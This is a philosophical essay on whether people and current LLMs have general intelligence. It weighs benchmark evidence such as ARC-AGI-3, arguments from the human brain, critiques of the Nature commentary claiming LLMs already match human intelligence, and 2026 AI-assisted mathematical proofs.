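The other kind of unfairness, which Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss an ability because a machine exercises it differently from a person. A program with a general method for adding can add, even if no person uses that method, whereas a program that only looks up memorised sums cannot really add, because it fails on any sum not in its memory. Millière and Rathkopf think the test should be how flexible and general the method is, not how human it looks.

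This approach could excuse any failure, because someone can always claim that a model has an ability but some unidentified obstacle kept the model from showing it. Researchers can test this claim by removing the supposed obstacle and checking whether the model then succeeds. For example, Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it kept its earlier reasoning. This suggests that most of its failures under the standard setup came from losing track of its reasoning, not from an inability to work out the games.

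Success in at least one of many attempts is weaker evidence of ability than success on a single try. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail easy questions for lack of ability, because in nearly every family of questions they get at least one of 16 answers right. But a model with only a 20% chance of getting each answer right would get at least one of 16 right 97% of the time. The models' high scores on a single try are much better evidence.

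### Tests that flatter machines

The opposite worry is that a machine does well because it has practised on similar material. Most people who took the ARC tests had never seen such puzzles. But AI developers can generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the correct ones. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says this seems to have happened with the first two ARC tests, whether or not developers intended it.

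Its evidence comes from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Models receive the grids as numbers, and the instructions in this case mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor which colour each number represents. The model had presumably seen a lot of ARC material in training.

The tasks were private, so this doesn't mean that the model had memorised the answers. It was more like SF, the runner who trained himself to remember digits. Each sequence was new to him, but his score was a poor guide to the rest of his memory. Similarly, a model with a lot of practice on coloured grids may be worse at unfamiliar problems than its ARC score suggests.

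The makers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to prevent this by making the private games differ from the public ones. They also say they will try to discount gains from training aimed at their test, which is hard to do while developers keep their training data secret. People also bring prior experience to the games. Many of the participants in San Francisco must have played video games, and all of them had a lifetime's experience of moving objects around. The makers count an understanding of objects, simple physics and goals as basic knowledge that any player may use, but people and models acquire it in very different ways.

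The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has proposed that AI researchers adopt the methods of psychologists who study babies and animals. These psychologists can't ask their subjects to explain themselves, and they have learned to be suspicious of impressive results. For example, a horse named Clever Hans in early twentieth-century Germany seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. He was responding to small, unintended movements by the questioner, and could not answer when the questioner didn't know the answer. Mitchell wants AI researchers to look for other explanations when a system succeeds, by running control experiments, varying the questions, studying the mistakes as well as the score, and repeating one another's work.

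She has also built tests along these lines. Her ConceptARC puzzles, published with colleagues in 2023, are grouped by idea, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". A solver who has grasped an idea should apply it successfully in many puzzles, whereas a lucky shortcut will probably work in only a few. *Humanity's First Exam* uses variants of its questions for a similar purpose. The leading models did almost as well on the variants as on the original questions, which is fairly reassuring.

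Variants can introduce new problems, as a dispute over letter puzzles shows. If abcd changes to abce, then ijkl should change to ijkm, because the last letter moves forward by one. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that LLMs could match or beat the average person at these analogies. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then gave models the same sort of puzzle with a scrambled alphabet, and the models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

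Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version also requires counting along an unfamiliar alphabet, which the models of the time did badly without a tool such as a code interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the result. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the scrambled alphabet to find the next letter. Researchers could test the explanation by giving the models a tool for counting and by hiding the alphabet from people after they have read it.

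## Does the human brain prove that a generally intelligent machine can be built?

Test scores show what an AI system can do now. Whether a machine could ever have general intelligence is a separate question, and the usual argument that one could takes its evidence from people:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. The human brain, a physical object, produces it.
3. What one physical system does, another can do.
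4. So a machine could have general intelligence.

This is an existence proof, an argument that something is possible because an example already exists. Taken literally, the third premise is false, since a brick can't digest food. It has to mean that people could build *some* object that does what a brain does. But "could" might mean that the laws of physics allow such an object, or that engineers could work out how to make one in a reasonable time. The existence of brains is excellent evidence for the first claim and much weaker evidence for the second.

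### Does the argument need the word "general"?

The conclusion is about general intelligence only because the first premise is. The other two premises would be just as plausible for any other human ability, so we can replace "general intelligence" with a list of abilities. People hold conversations, plan journeys, keep accounts and learn new trades in middle age. Brains produce these abilities, so a machine could have them too. This conclusion is nearly as significant, because a machine that could do everything on a long list of this kind would matter just as much whether or not we called it generally intelligent. Even LeCun, who denies that people are general, could accept this version of the argument.

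The list version of the argument can't support conclusions about tasks that aren't on the list. Anyone who argues that a machine could learn *anything* because people can must first show that people can learn anything, and no computable learner can learn every computable pattern. The argument also fails for g, which describes differences between people rather than something a single brain produces.

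The second premise needs a qualification, because an adult's range of skills depends on culture as well as on a brain. An engineer who built a perfect newborn brain would still have to raise and teach it before it had those skills.

### Copying a brain, or repeating evolution

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), gave two more careful versions of the argument. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. His first version relies on emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour:

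1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will be able to emulate it.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.

"Before long" means within centuries, and possible obstacles include nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers supports the first premise by comparing the brain with other organs, which all seem to consist of parts that obey physical laws. He supports the second by arguing that we can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as we like, so we can do the same for anything made of them.

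Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a machine that uses the same processes, since the argument doesn't require an ordinary computer. The philosopher John Searle argued that an emulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, because a machine's behaviour is what would change the world.

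This leaves the possibility that something nonphysical helps to run the brain. René Descartes believed this in the seventeenth century, partly because of human generality. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that Descartes thought a machine might utter particular words in response to particular prompts, but could never use words appropriately in the indefinitely varied circumstances people can handle. His evidence was ordinary conversation, which shows that people can cope with a great many circumstances but doesn't show that they can cope with an unlimited number. LLMs now give fitting replies on a very wide range of subjects, so varied conversation is no longer much evidence of a nonphysical mind. Chalmers sees little evidence for this kind of dualism, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

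The emulation argument works without a definition of intelligence. A good enough copy of an accountant's brain could keep accounts, and could learn plumbing if the accountant could. This holds however general or specialised people turn out to be. But the argument shows only that a copy of a brain could do these things. A machine of a different design, such as an LLM, might not be able to.

Chalmers's second version starts from evolution:

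1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, we can produce AI before long.
3. So there will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.

The idea is that evolution had no intelligence or foresight, and engineers have both, so they should be able to produce general intelligence much faster. One objection is that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck. Our existence is no evidence against this, because even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. Chalmers responds by adding to the first premise that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously", which clarifies the argument but leaves the amount of luck unknown. Luck matters less for brain emulation, because researchers can study existing brains and don't need to repeat their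 evolution.

General intelligence does not appear in either version. Chalmers uses the term "human level", and when he discusses growth beyond it, he considers replacing intelligence with specific abilities such as programming.

### Is the brain too complex to model?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) accept that the mind is entirely physical but argue that no machine will ever have general intelligence. They first made this case in a 2022 book and restated it in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that a computer can only run algorithms, and that every algorithm implements a mathematical model. The brain is a complex system whose parts affect one another. It constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in different contexts. Mathematics can model such systems only partially, they say, so no program can reproduce everything a brain does.

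The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling a fair die is ergodic, because one person's million rolls and a million people's single rolls will both average about 3.5.

Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average amount of money across all players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original money. After 20 rounds, someone who started with $100 and won half the time has about $35. The average across all players is about $265, because a few very lucky players have far more than that.

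Machine learning also depends on the future resembling the past. Developers measure a model's errors on examples, and the results are a reliable guide to later performance only if later cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its environment are non-ergodic, so later cases will always differ and good results in training do not guarantee good results afterwards.

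Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee. But the gamble can be analysed mathematically. A short program could work out that players should stake only a quarter of their money each round, which turns a typical loss of 5% a round into a gain of about 0.6%. Landgrebe and Smith say that simple cases like this one don't generalise to real complex systems. If so, non-ergodicity alone isn't enough to make a machine fail, and their argument depends on the separate claim that nobody can obtain adequate models of such systems.

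Landgrebe and Smith also answer two theoretical arguments for AGI. One is based on the universal approximation theorems of 1989, which show that a neural network with a single hidden layer can match any continuous function as closely as we like over a limited range of inputs. They reply that the theorems don't show that training will find the right settings. This is correct, so the theorems can't prove that AGI is achievable. They add that the theorems assume a fixed function, while complex systems keep changing. This is less convincing, because a fixed function can produce changing behaviour if its input includes what has happened so far. For example, an LLM's parameters normally stay fixed during a conversation, but its replies depend on everything already in the conversation.

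The other argument uses the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. According to the principle, a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, though the computer may have to be a quantum one. If the brain is such a system, a computer can simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith raise three objections:

- The principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem.
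- A simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, along with their surroundings, and nobody can measure that.
- Even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events, and would not predict an open environment.

The second objection is serious for anyone who wants to copy a brain particle by particle, but Chalmers's argument requires only approximately the same behaviour. The particles in a person's brain are never in the same arrangement twice, yet the person can still do arithmetic, so most of that detail can't matter. A generally intelligent machine also doesn't have to do exactly what a particular person would have done, as long as it does about as well. The third objection applies equally to people, who can't predict an open environment either.

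Landgrebe and Smith believe that people can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. This is a very strong form of generality, and they support the claim only by citing their own book. The explorers Burke and Wills, who weakened and died while eating badly prepared nardoo, are evidence against it, as is SF, who could repeat only about seven digits until he had practised. People can only guess in a new situation that has nothing in common with earlier ones, and when there is something in common, a machine might learn it too.

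Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests because they can't handle sequences of symbols that weren't in their training data. This already looks wrong, since almost any long sentence is new and LLMs handle new sentences all the time. GPT-6 Astra also did well on the private games of ARC-AGI-3, which differ from the public ones. Landgrebe and Smith reply to results like these that many benchmarks are faulty. For example, OpenAI audited 138 programming problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. But some of those flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which would make a model look worse than it was. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible.

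### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that a computer could in principle do what a mind does, but quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. They claim that making a human-like system by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could ever finish. For example, on a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰.

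In one thought experiment, an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, collects pairs of situations and human responses to them. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that responds to situations as people do. The conditions are generous. The data contain no errors, any learning method is allowed, and a suitable program exists. The program only has to do slightly better than chance, which is 1% if ten of 1,000 possible responses are human-like in each situation. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time.

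The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver sees examples of inputs, each with an answer of 0 or 1, and knows that either some short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, given standard but unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check).

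Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. We could give it the puzzle's inputs as "situations" and the answers as "behaviour", then test the program it produces on new examples. If the program beat chance, the first possibility would be true. If repeated attempts failed, the second would almost certainly be true. The method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. Since that is impossible, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

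Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof begins with data about human behaviour but then requires the learning method to work on the puzzle's data, which can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. This is a flaw because human behaviour has a lot of structure, so a method could learn from people and still fail on the puzzle. People's chess moves, for instance, nearly always follow the rules of chess.

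The same reasoning would show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection, though neural networks had learned to do so by 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved that no fast method can learn *every* pattern of a certain kind, and Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists already knew something very similar. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

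The proof could still work if human generality made people's behaviour as varied as the puzzle's data. Van Rooij and colleagues describe people as able to "incorporate arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems". They add that researchers generally assume people with pen and paper can compute anything computable. If people can carry out any algorithm, some of their behaviour might follow the patterns that are impossible to learn.

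Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is too small. If they use paper and the data include their written steps, learning becomes easier. If the data leave those steps out, the task may be impossible for an uninteresting reason. For example, neither a machine nor another person could learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret list of random numbers. If the situation includes the instructions for an algorithm, a machine can follow them instead of guessing the results.

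Van Rooij and colleagues offer little evidence that human intelligence is this general. Their example is a person who plays chess, works out why the opponent has angrily left the room, and later uses the incident in a novel. This shows impressive breadth, but not an ability to solve arbitrary problems.

Children are also a problem for the claim. A child sees only a limited and messy sample of other people's behaviour, yet within a few years learns to behave in human ways far more often than chance would produce. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that a child starts with a human brain, which is already suited to the task. But Dr. Ingenia may use any method, including one with a similar built-in advantage. Guerzhoy calls this advantage an inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some patterns over others, and thinks that any successful proof would have to show that no suitable bias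 is available.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, also uses the existence proof to argue against claims of intractability. If no physical process could feasibly produce beings with human-level language, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such a coincidence. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that *every* route to human-level language is intractable. It is less effective against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution could produce any creature that survived and didn't have to imitate an existing species from examples of its behaviour.

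### People as universal explainers

David Deutsch, whose principle Landgrebe and Smith reject, believes that people have an even stronger form of generality and that machines can have it too. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers", meaning they can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. He thinks a mind either can go on creating new explanations without limit or can't, and that universality in computers is all-or-nothing in the same way. A calculating machine with too few basic operations is limited, but a small addition can enable it to compute anything computable. People differ in knowledge, speed and memory, but computers and notes can make up for a lack of speed or memory.

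Deutsch argues that a machine can be a universal explainer because the brain is physical and a universal computer can simulate it, so some program must have the same ability. This is the ordinary existence proof, and it would work equally well if human understanding had limits. He argued in 2012 that nobody knew how to write such a program, because nobody understood how people create explanations.

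Deutsch's evidence that human understanding has no limits comes partly from science, since people have even worked out what makes stars shine. Like the Boeing 747, this shows how far people have got, but it doesn't show that there are no limits. Deutsch also argues that if some things were permanently beyond human understanding, believing in them would be like believing in the supernatural. That doesn't follow, because electricity is beyond chimpanzees' understanding and isn't supernatural. Deutsch would answer that people have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees haven't, but this assumes that there is a single threshold and nothing beyond it. Mathematicians can prove that a given machine is a universal computer because they have a precise definition of one, but nobody has a comparable definition of a universal explainer.

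*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) also uses a strong definition of general intelligence, as the capacity to acquire skills in *any* domain, given enough time and information. Bakshi takes people as the only known example and draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to propose 23 requirements that any general intelligence must meet. Since progress on one requirement doesn't bring progress on the others, Bakshi concludes that neither larger models nor any single advance in design can produce AGI.

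One example is enough to show that something is possible, but it is poor evidence of what is necessary. Someone who had seen only birds could conclude that flight is possible, but might also conclude that it requires feathers. Bakshi recognises this danger and keeps only requirements that seem necessary for any general intelligence, though it is hard to be sure which those are. One of Bakshi's requirements is that an agent's symbols must connect to the world, partly because an agent without such a connection couldn't be a witness or sign a contract. Even if that is true, it concerns what courts require and doesn't show that such an agent couldn't learn a new skill.

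## If people have general intelligence, do current AI systems have it too?

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that some machines already have general intelligence. The *Nature* commentary, by four researchers in philosophy, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego, drew many replies. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published earlier in Noema, made a similar claim and compared LLMs to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but already general-purpose.

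In outline, the *Nature* argument is:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. We credit them with it because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. We should judge machines by the same standard.
4. By that standard, current LLMs do as well as people or better.
5. So current LLMs have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues state the first premise as an assumption. They call the view that nobody has general intelligence "coherent and philosophically interesting" but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. Easwaran, who doubts that Turing would have extended universality from computation to intelligence, writes at Daily Nous that this assumption is the important step.

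They use "general intelligence" to mean both breadth and depth of ability. A system needs strong abilities in many areas, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. They set no exact threshold. Children, average adults and Einstein all have general intelligence to different degrees, and a pocket calculator has none.

The article treats four things as unnecessary for general intelligence, according to Erika Johnson's account of it for the university. One is perfection, since few people know everything even about their own specialty. Another is mastery of every subject, which no individual has. The other two are working the way a brain does and exceeding human ability.

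They then sort the evidence into three tiers:

| Tier | What it requires | Did they think LLMs had reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | No |

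In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they recognised the actual people as human. Few people reach the second tier. Chen and colleagues conclude that we credit individuals with general intelligence on "much weaker evidence" than LLMs have already provided.

### Which abilities count?

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Critics object that LLMs have no bodies. Chen and colleagues reply that this objection shows an anthropocentric bias, because people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. Daniel Story, a commenter at Daily Nous, finds this reply "shifty" because the definition is itself about human tasks, and an alien with no limbs to control couldn't do all of them.

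Chen and colleagues can answer that the informal definition was only a starting point, which they refine by considering clear cases. An alien who could talk well about almost anything would have both breadth and depth. But the refined definition is vaguer, because someone now has to decide how many areas are enough, whereas with the first definition we at least knew which tasks to check.

Children learn from few examples, while LLMs need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is true, but the one-year player is a much better learner. The parity argument is therefore about breadth. The best evidence that people have general intelligence is that a baby can learn the skills of any society it grows up in, which shows general learning ability. An LLM could match people in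 breadth without matching them in learning ability.

Other critics think that general intelligence requires goals of one's own. Chen and colleagues disagree, comparing LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which people would regard as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one commenter objects that in a truly new situation nobody has specified the task, so a system without goals has to wait for a person to do so. Another replies that reasoning models already set themselves subgoals, and that companies avoid giving models larger goals of their own because that would be dangerous. If so, the lack of independent goals is partly a product decision, and it limits what LLMs do unprompted more than the range of things they can do on request.

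*Turing cycles*, a philosopher's blog post, argues that the question is flawed because human-level intelligence is a "tangle of related things", so LLMs have it in one sense and lack it in another. The post adds that people often use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, so applying the term to LLMs suggests much more than broad abilities.

Chen and colleagues could accept most of this, since they allow that general intelligence comes in different profiles. Athletic ability is also a mix of different abilities, and we can still call a decathlete athletic. But the abilities that make up general intelligence often don't occur together in LLMs the way they usually do in people. A commenter at Leiter Reports describes how the statistician Gary Smith asked LLMs to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew the animal well but placed the labels more or less at random, with "ear" pointing to a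 foot, for example. Another commenter expected engineers to fix this within three years, and they may well. Still, nobody would think to check whether a person who can draw a possum knows where its ears are. Calling an LLM generally intelligent therefore tells us less about what it can do than calling a person generally intelligent does.

### A machine that looks everything up

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who commented on both blogs, argues that no amount of good behaviour is enough to show that a system is intelligent. A sufficiently large lookup table could respond correctly to anything someone typed, yet nobody would call it intelligent.

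*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, gives the classic version of this argument. Block imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour and store them all in a machine. There are finitely many, because there are finitely many words. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine would pass any one-hour Turing test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster," since any clever pun it made would be one that a programmer had thought of.

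Nobody could build a machine that stores every sensible conversation and looks up its replies. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives 10⁴⁰⁰ as the number of possible 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Most of those are gibberish, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. An LLM with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk, so it can't be looking up whole conversations.

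Maudlin considers size irrelevant because Block's example is about what intelligence *is*. If an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, intelligence can't consist of behaviour alone. Block's example does seem to establish this. But Chen and colleagues make the weaker claim that behaviour is evidence of intelligence. Similarly, it is logically possible for minerals to form the shape of a dinosaur skeleton by chance, but a skeleton in the rock is still excellent evidence of a dinosaur.

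Maudlin goes further, saying LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can produce good outputs without being larger than the universe. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

There is also more direct evidence that LLMs don't work by lookup. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), research tracing the computations inside LLMs has made it increasingly hard to see these models as memorised tables or as statistics about which words tend to follow which.

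Block's argument leaves open whether LLMs are intelligent. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent just because their minds worked differently from ours. He rules out only certain ways of producing behaviour, and says that a machine with general methods of learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own. But he admits that he can't say exactly how rich a system's processing has to be for it to be intelligent.

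### Knowing where an answer came from

Maudlin has a second argument, which doesn't depend on lookup tables. When we judge that other people are intelligent, we rely on more than their behaviour. We also know that they have human brains and are not secretly using a phone. Similarly, a quick look is enough to tell that an apple in a grocery shop grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if we knew that a lot of people had been making imitation fruit.

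In Block's chess example, Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in the other game. Anyone watching either game would think Jones was brilliant until they learned the method.

Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) that engineers designed LLMs to produce text that looks thoughtful, so treating such text as evidence of thought is circular.

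Maudlin and Salvaggio are right that the source of a performance matters, and this weakens the claim that we accept less evidence from people. Suppose we start out 99% sure that a stranger has broad competence, because nearly all adults do, but only 10% sure that a new machine does. Suppose also that a broadly competent speaker is nine times as likely to hold a good conversation as one who isn't. If we apply the same standard to both, one good conversation should leave us 99.9% sure of the stranger and 50% sure of the machine.

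But the gap closes as evidence accumulates. After four good conversations, if each is independent evidence, we should be 99.9% sure that the machine is competent too. More good behaviour would tell us nothing only if an incompetent machine were just as likely to produce it, as Block's machine would be. So critics need to explain how an LLM without broad competence could do so well on so many different tasks.

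Imitation is a much better explanation for some AI outputs than for others. A model can imitate the tone of a wise friend, but a program it writes has to run, and resembling working code isn't enough to make it run. Salvaggio largely accepts this, and says that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law, gives an example of what LLMs can't learn from text. Judges sometimes decide cases for political or economic reasons that they leave out of their written opinions. LLMs learn from the opinions, so they decide cases as law students do, by applying the official rules. This is a plausible limit on models that learn only from written decisions, but it isn't a good argument that LLMs lack the general intelligence people have, because law students have general intelligence if people do.

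### Does the known mechanism explain everything?

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat both people and LLMs as black boxes, when only people are. We don't fully understand how the brain produces thought, so we have to explain people's behaviour by their intelligence. We do know how LLMs work, because engineers built them to predict the next piece of text by statistical optimisation, and Vannacci considers that enough to explain what they do. In Vannacci's view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show that the known mechanism can't fully account for a system's behaviour.

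If neuroscientists could fully explain human behaviour by the activity of neurons, people would fail Vannacci's test, though nothing about them would have changed. Vannacci could reply that people would still count as intelligent because we formed the concept of intelligence by observing them. But then we would no longer be crediting people with intelligence because their behaviour lacks another explanation.

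*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) answers this kind of argument in more detail, pointing out that explanations at different levels need not compete. A person can reach for a glass because of signals in the motor cortex and also because they are thirsty. Anyone who thinks matrix multiplication rules out reasoning in an LLM has to explain why the firing of neurons doesn't rule it out in people.

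They also point out that "it predicts the next word" explains little. To continue "2 + 2 =" correctly, a system has to get a sum right, and to continue a syllogism correctly, it has to draw the conclusion. The phrase describes the model's task but not how the model does it, and it doesn't help anyone foresee which problems a new model will solve. Similarly, knowing that natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners reproduce doesn't explain how anyone does long division.

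Vannacci replies in the Italian essay *Intelligenza umana e LLM* that a complex system isn't mysterious in principle just because its steps are hard to retrace. That is correct, but the brain probably isn't mysterious in principle either.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the objection sometimes works. An LLM can produce a convincing report of pain without being in pain, so if it reports pain, its training on human descriptions of pain is probably a complete explanation. Problem-solving is different, because an LLM can't correctly answer a long series of unfamiliar problems without some way of working them out.

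### Benchmarks and unfamiliar problems

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accept that LLMs score well on tests, but they think AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that Chen and colleagues reached their conclusion by weakening this definition. They argue that test results can mislead, because developers can train models on material much like the tests and a chatbot can pass a Turing test if its judges are gullible. They also cite medical studies that give reason to doubt the scores, in which models kept giving correct answers after researchers removed essential information but became unreliable after small changes to the questions.

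They also describe a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could also do this with new photographs, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason flexibly. This is a good reason not to infer general intelligence from one skill. But Chen and colleagues rely on a great many skills, and the pigeons had no others of this kind.

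Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite another study, in which LLMs often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as people did, but for different reasons. When the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models stayed confident. From this they conclude that people and models can behave similarly while judging in different ways. But overconfidence is also behaviour, and the study found it by comparing what people and models said. This is a reason to test behaviour more thoroughly, and it doesn't show that behaviour is the wrong thing to test.

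Their economic evidence is less direct. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines can do most of what people do. But the estimate is a forecast, and the studies they cite on how much work AI can automate are from 2023 and predate all the models Chen and colleagues had in mind.

A failure on an easy question can also have a cause other than a lack of intelligence. LLMs became notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues explain that the model receives the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters, so the mistake resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning. People also get easy questions wrong. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah.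 LLMs make a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a surgeon turns out to be a boy's mother. They often give the usual answer even when the riddle has been rewritten so that this answer no longer fits.

This is a fair reply to anyone who relies on a few embarrassing examples, but it doesn't show that LLMs are robust. Tests on unfamiliar material are better evidence, and recent results favour the models. GPT-6 Astra did well on the private games of ARC-AGI-3, and in *Humanity's First Exam* the leading models did almost as well on variants as on the original questions.

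### The mathematics of 2026

Quattrociocchi and colleagues were also unimpressed by AI's solutions to some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they wrote that the models had mostly searched and recombined existing techniques, and that some of the problems had remained open only because few people had tried them. Researchers who had worked on such solutions agreed, and in a paper quoted at Leiter Reports they described their results as "low-hanging fruit" that the right expert could easily have found. Several supposedly new solutions turned out to be in the literature already.

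This assessment was reasonable at the time, but it predates the proofs of May to November 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported. By July, mathematicians had a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, found with Anthropic's model Fable. Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

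Then on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

Experts had worked on these problems for decades, so they weren't easy. One commenter at Leiter Reports had seen no reason to expect LLMs ever to produce original proofs. The results also count against the suspicion that models only repeat what someone has put into them. In Block's machine, a programmer has thought of every clever reply in advance, but nobody had thought of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A proof may still combine known techniques, but most human proofs do that too.

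The proofs are weaker evidence of breadth. They cover several branches of mathematics, but mathematics is a single subject, and it is unusual in that a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Developers can therefore give models endless practice with automatic marking, which they can't do for running a school or calming a frightened child. People also did some of the work. Alpöge said he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

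With these results, AI has arguably reached the third tier in mathematics. Chen and colleagues did not claim in February that LLMs had reached this tier, and their argument did not depend on it, because hardly any people reach it.

### Without the first premise

Chen and colleagues conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." Someone who doubts that people have general intelligence can accept this, because it requires only that we treat people and LLMs alike. LeCun, for example, thinks that nobody has general intelligence, so he could agree that LLMs match people and conclude that LLMs lack it too.

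A critic can also run the argument backwards:

1. If behaviour is enough to show that people have general intelligence, it is enough to show that LLMs have it.
2. LLMs don't have general intelligence.
3. So behaviour was never enough, even for people.

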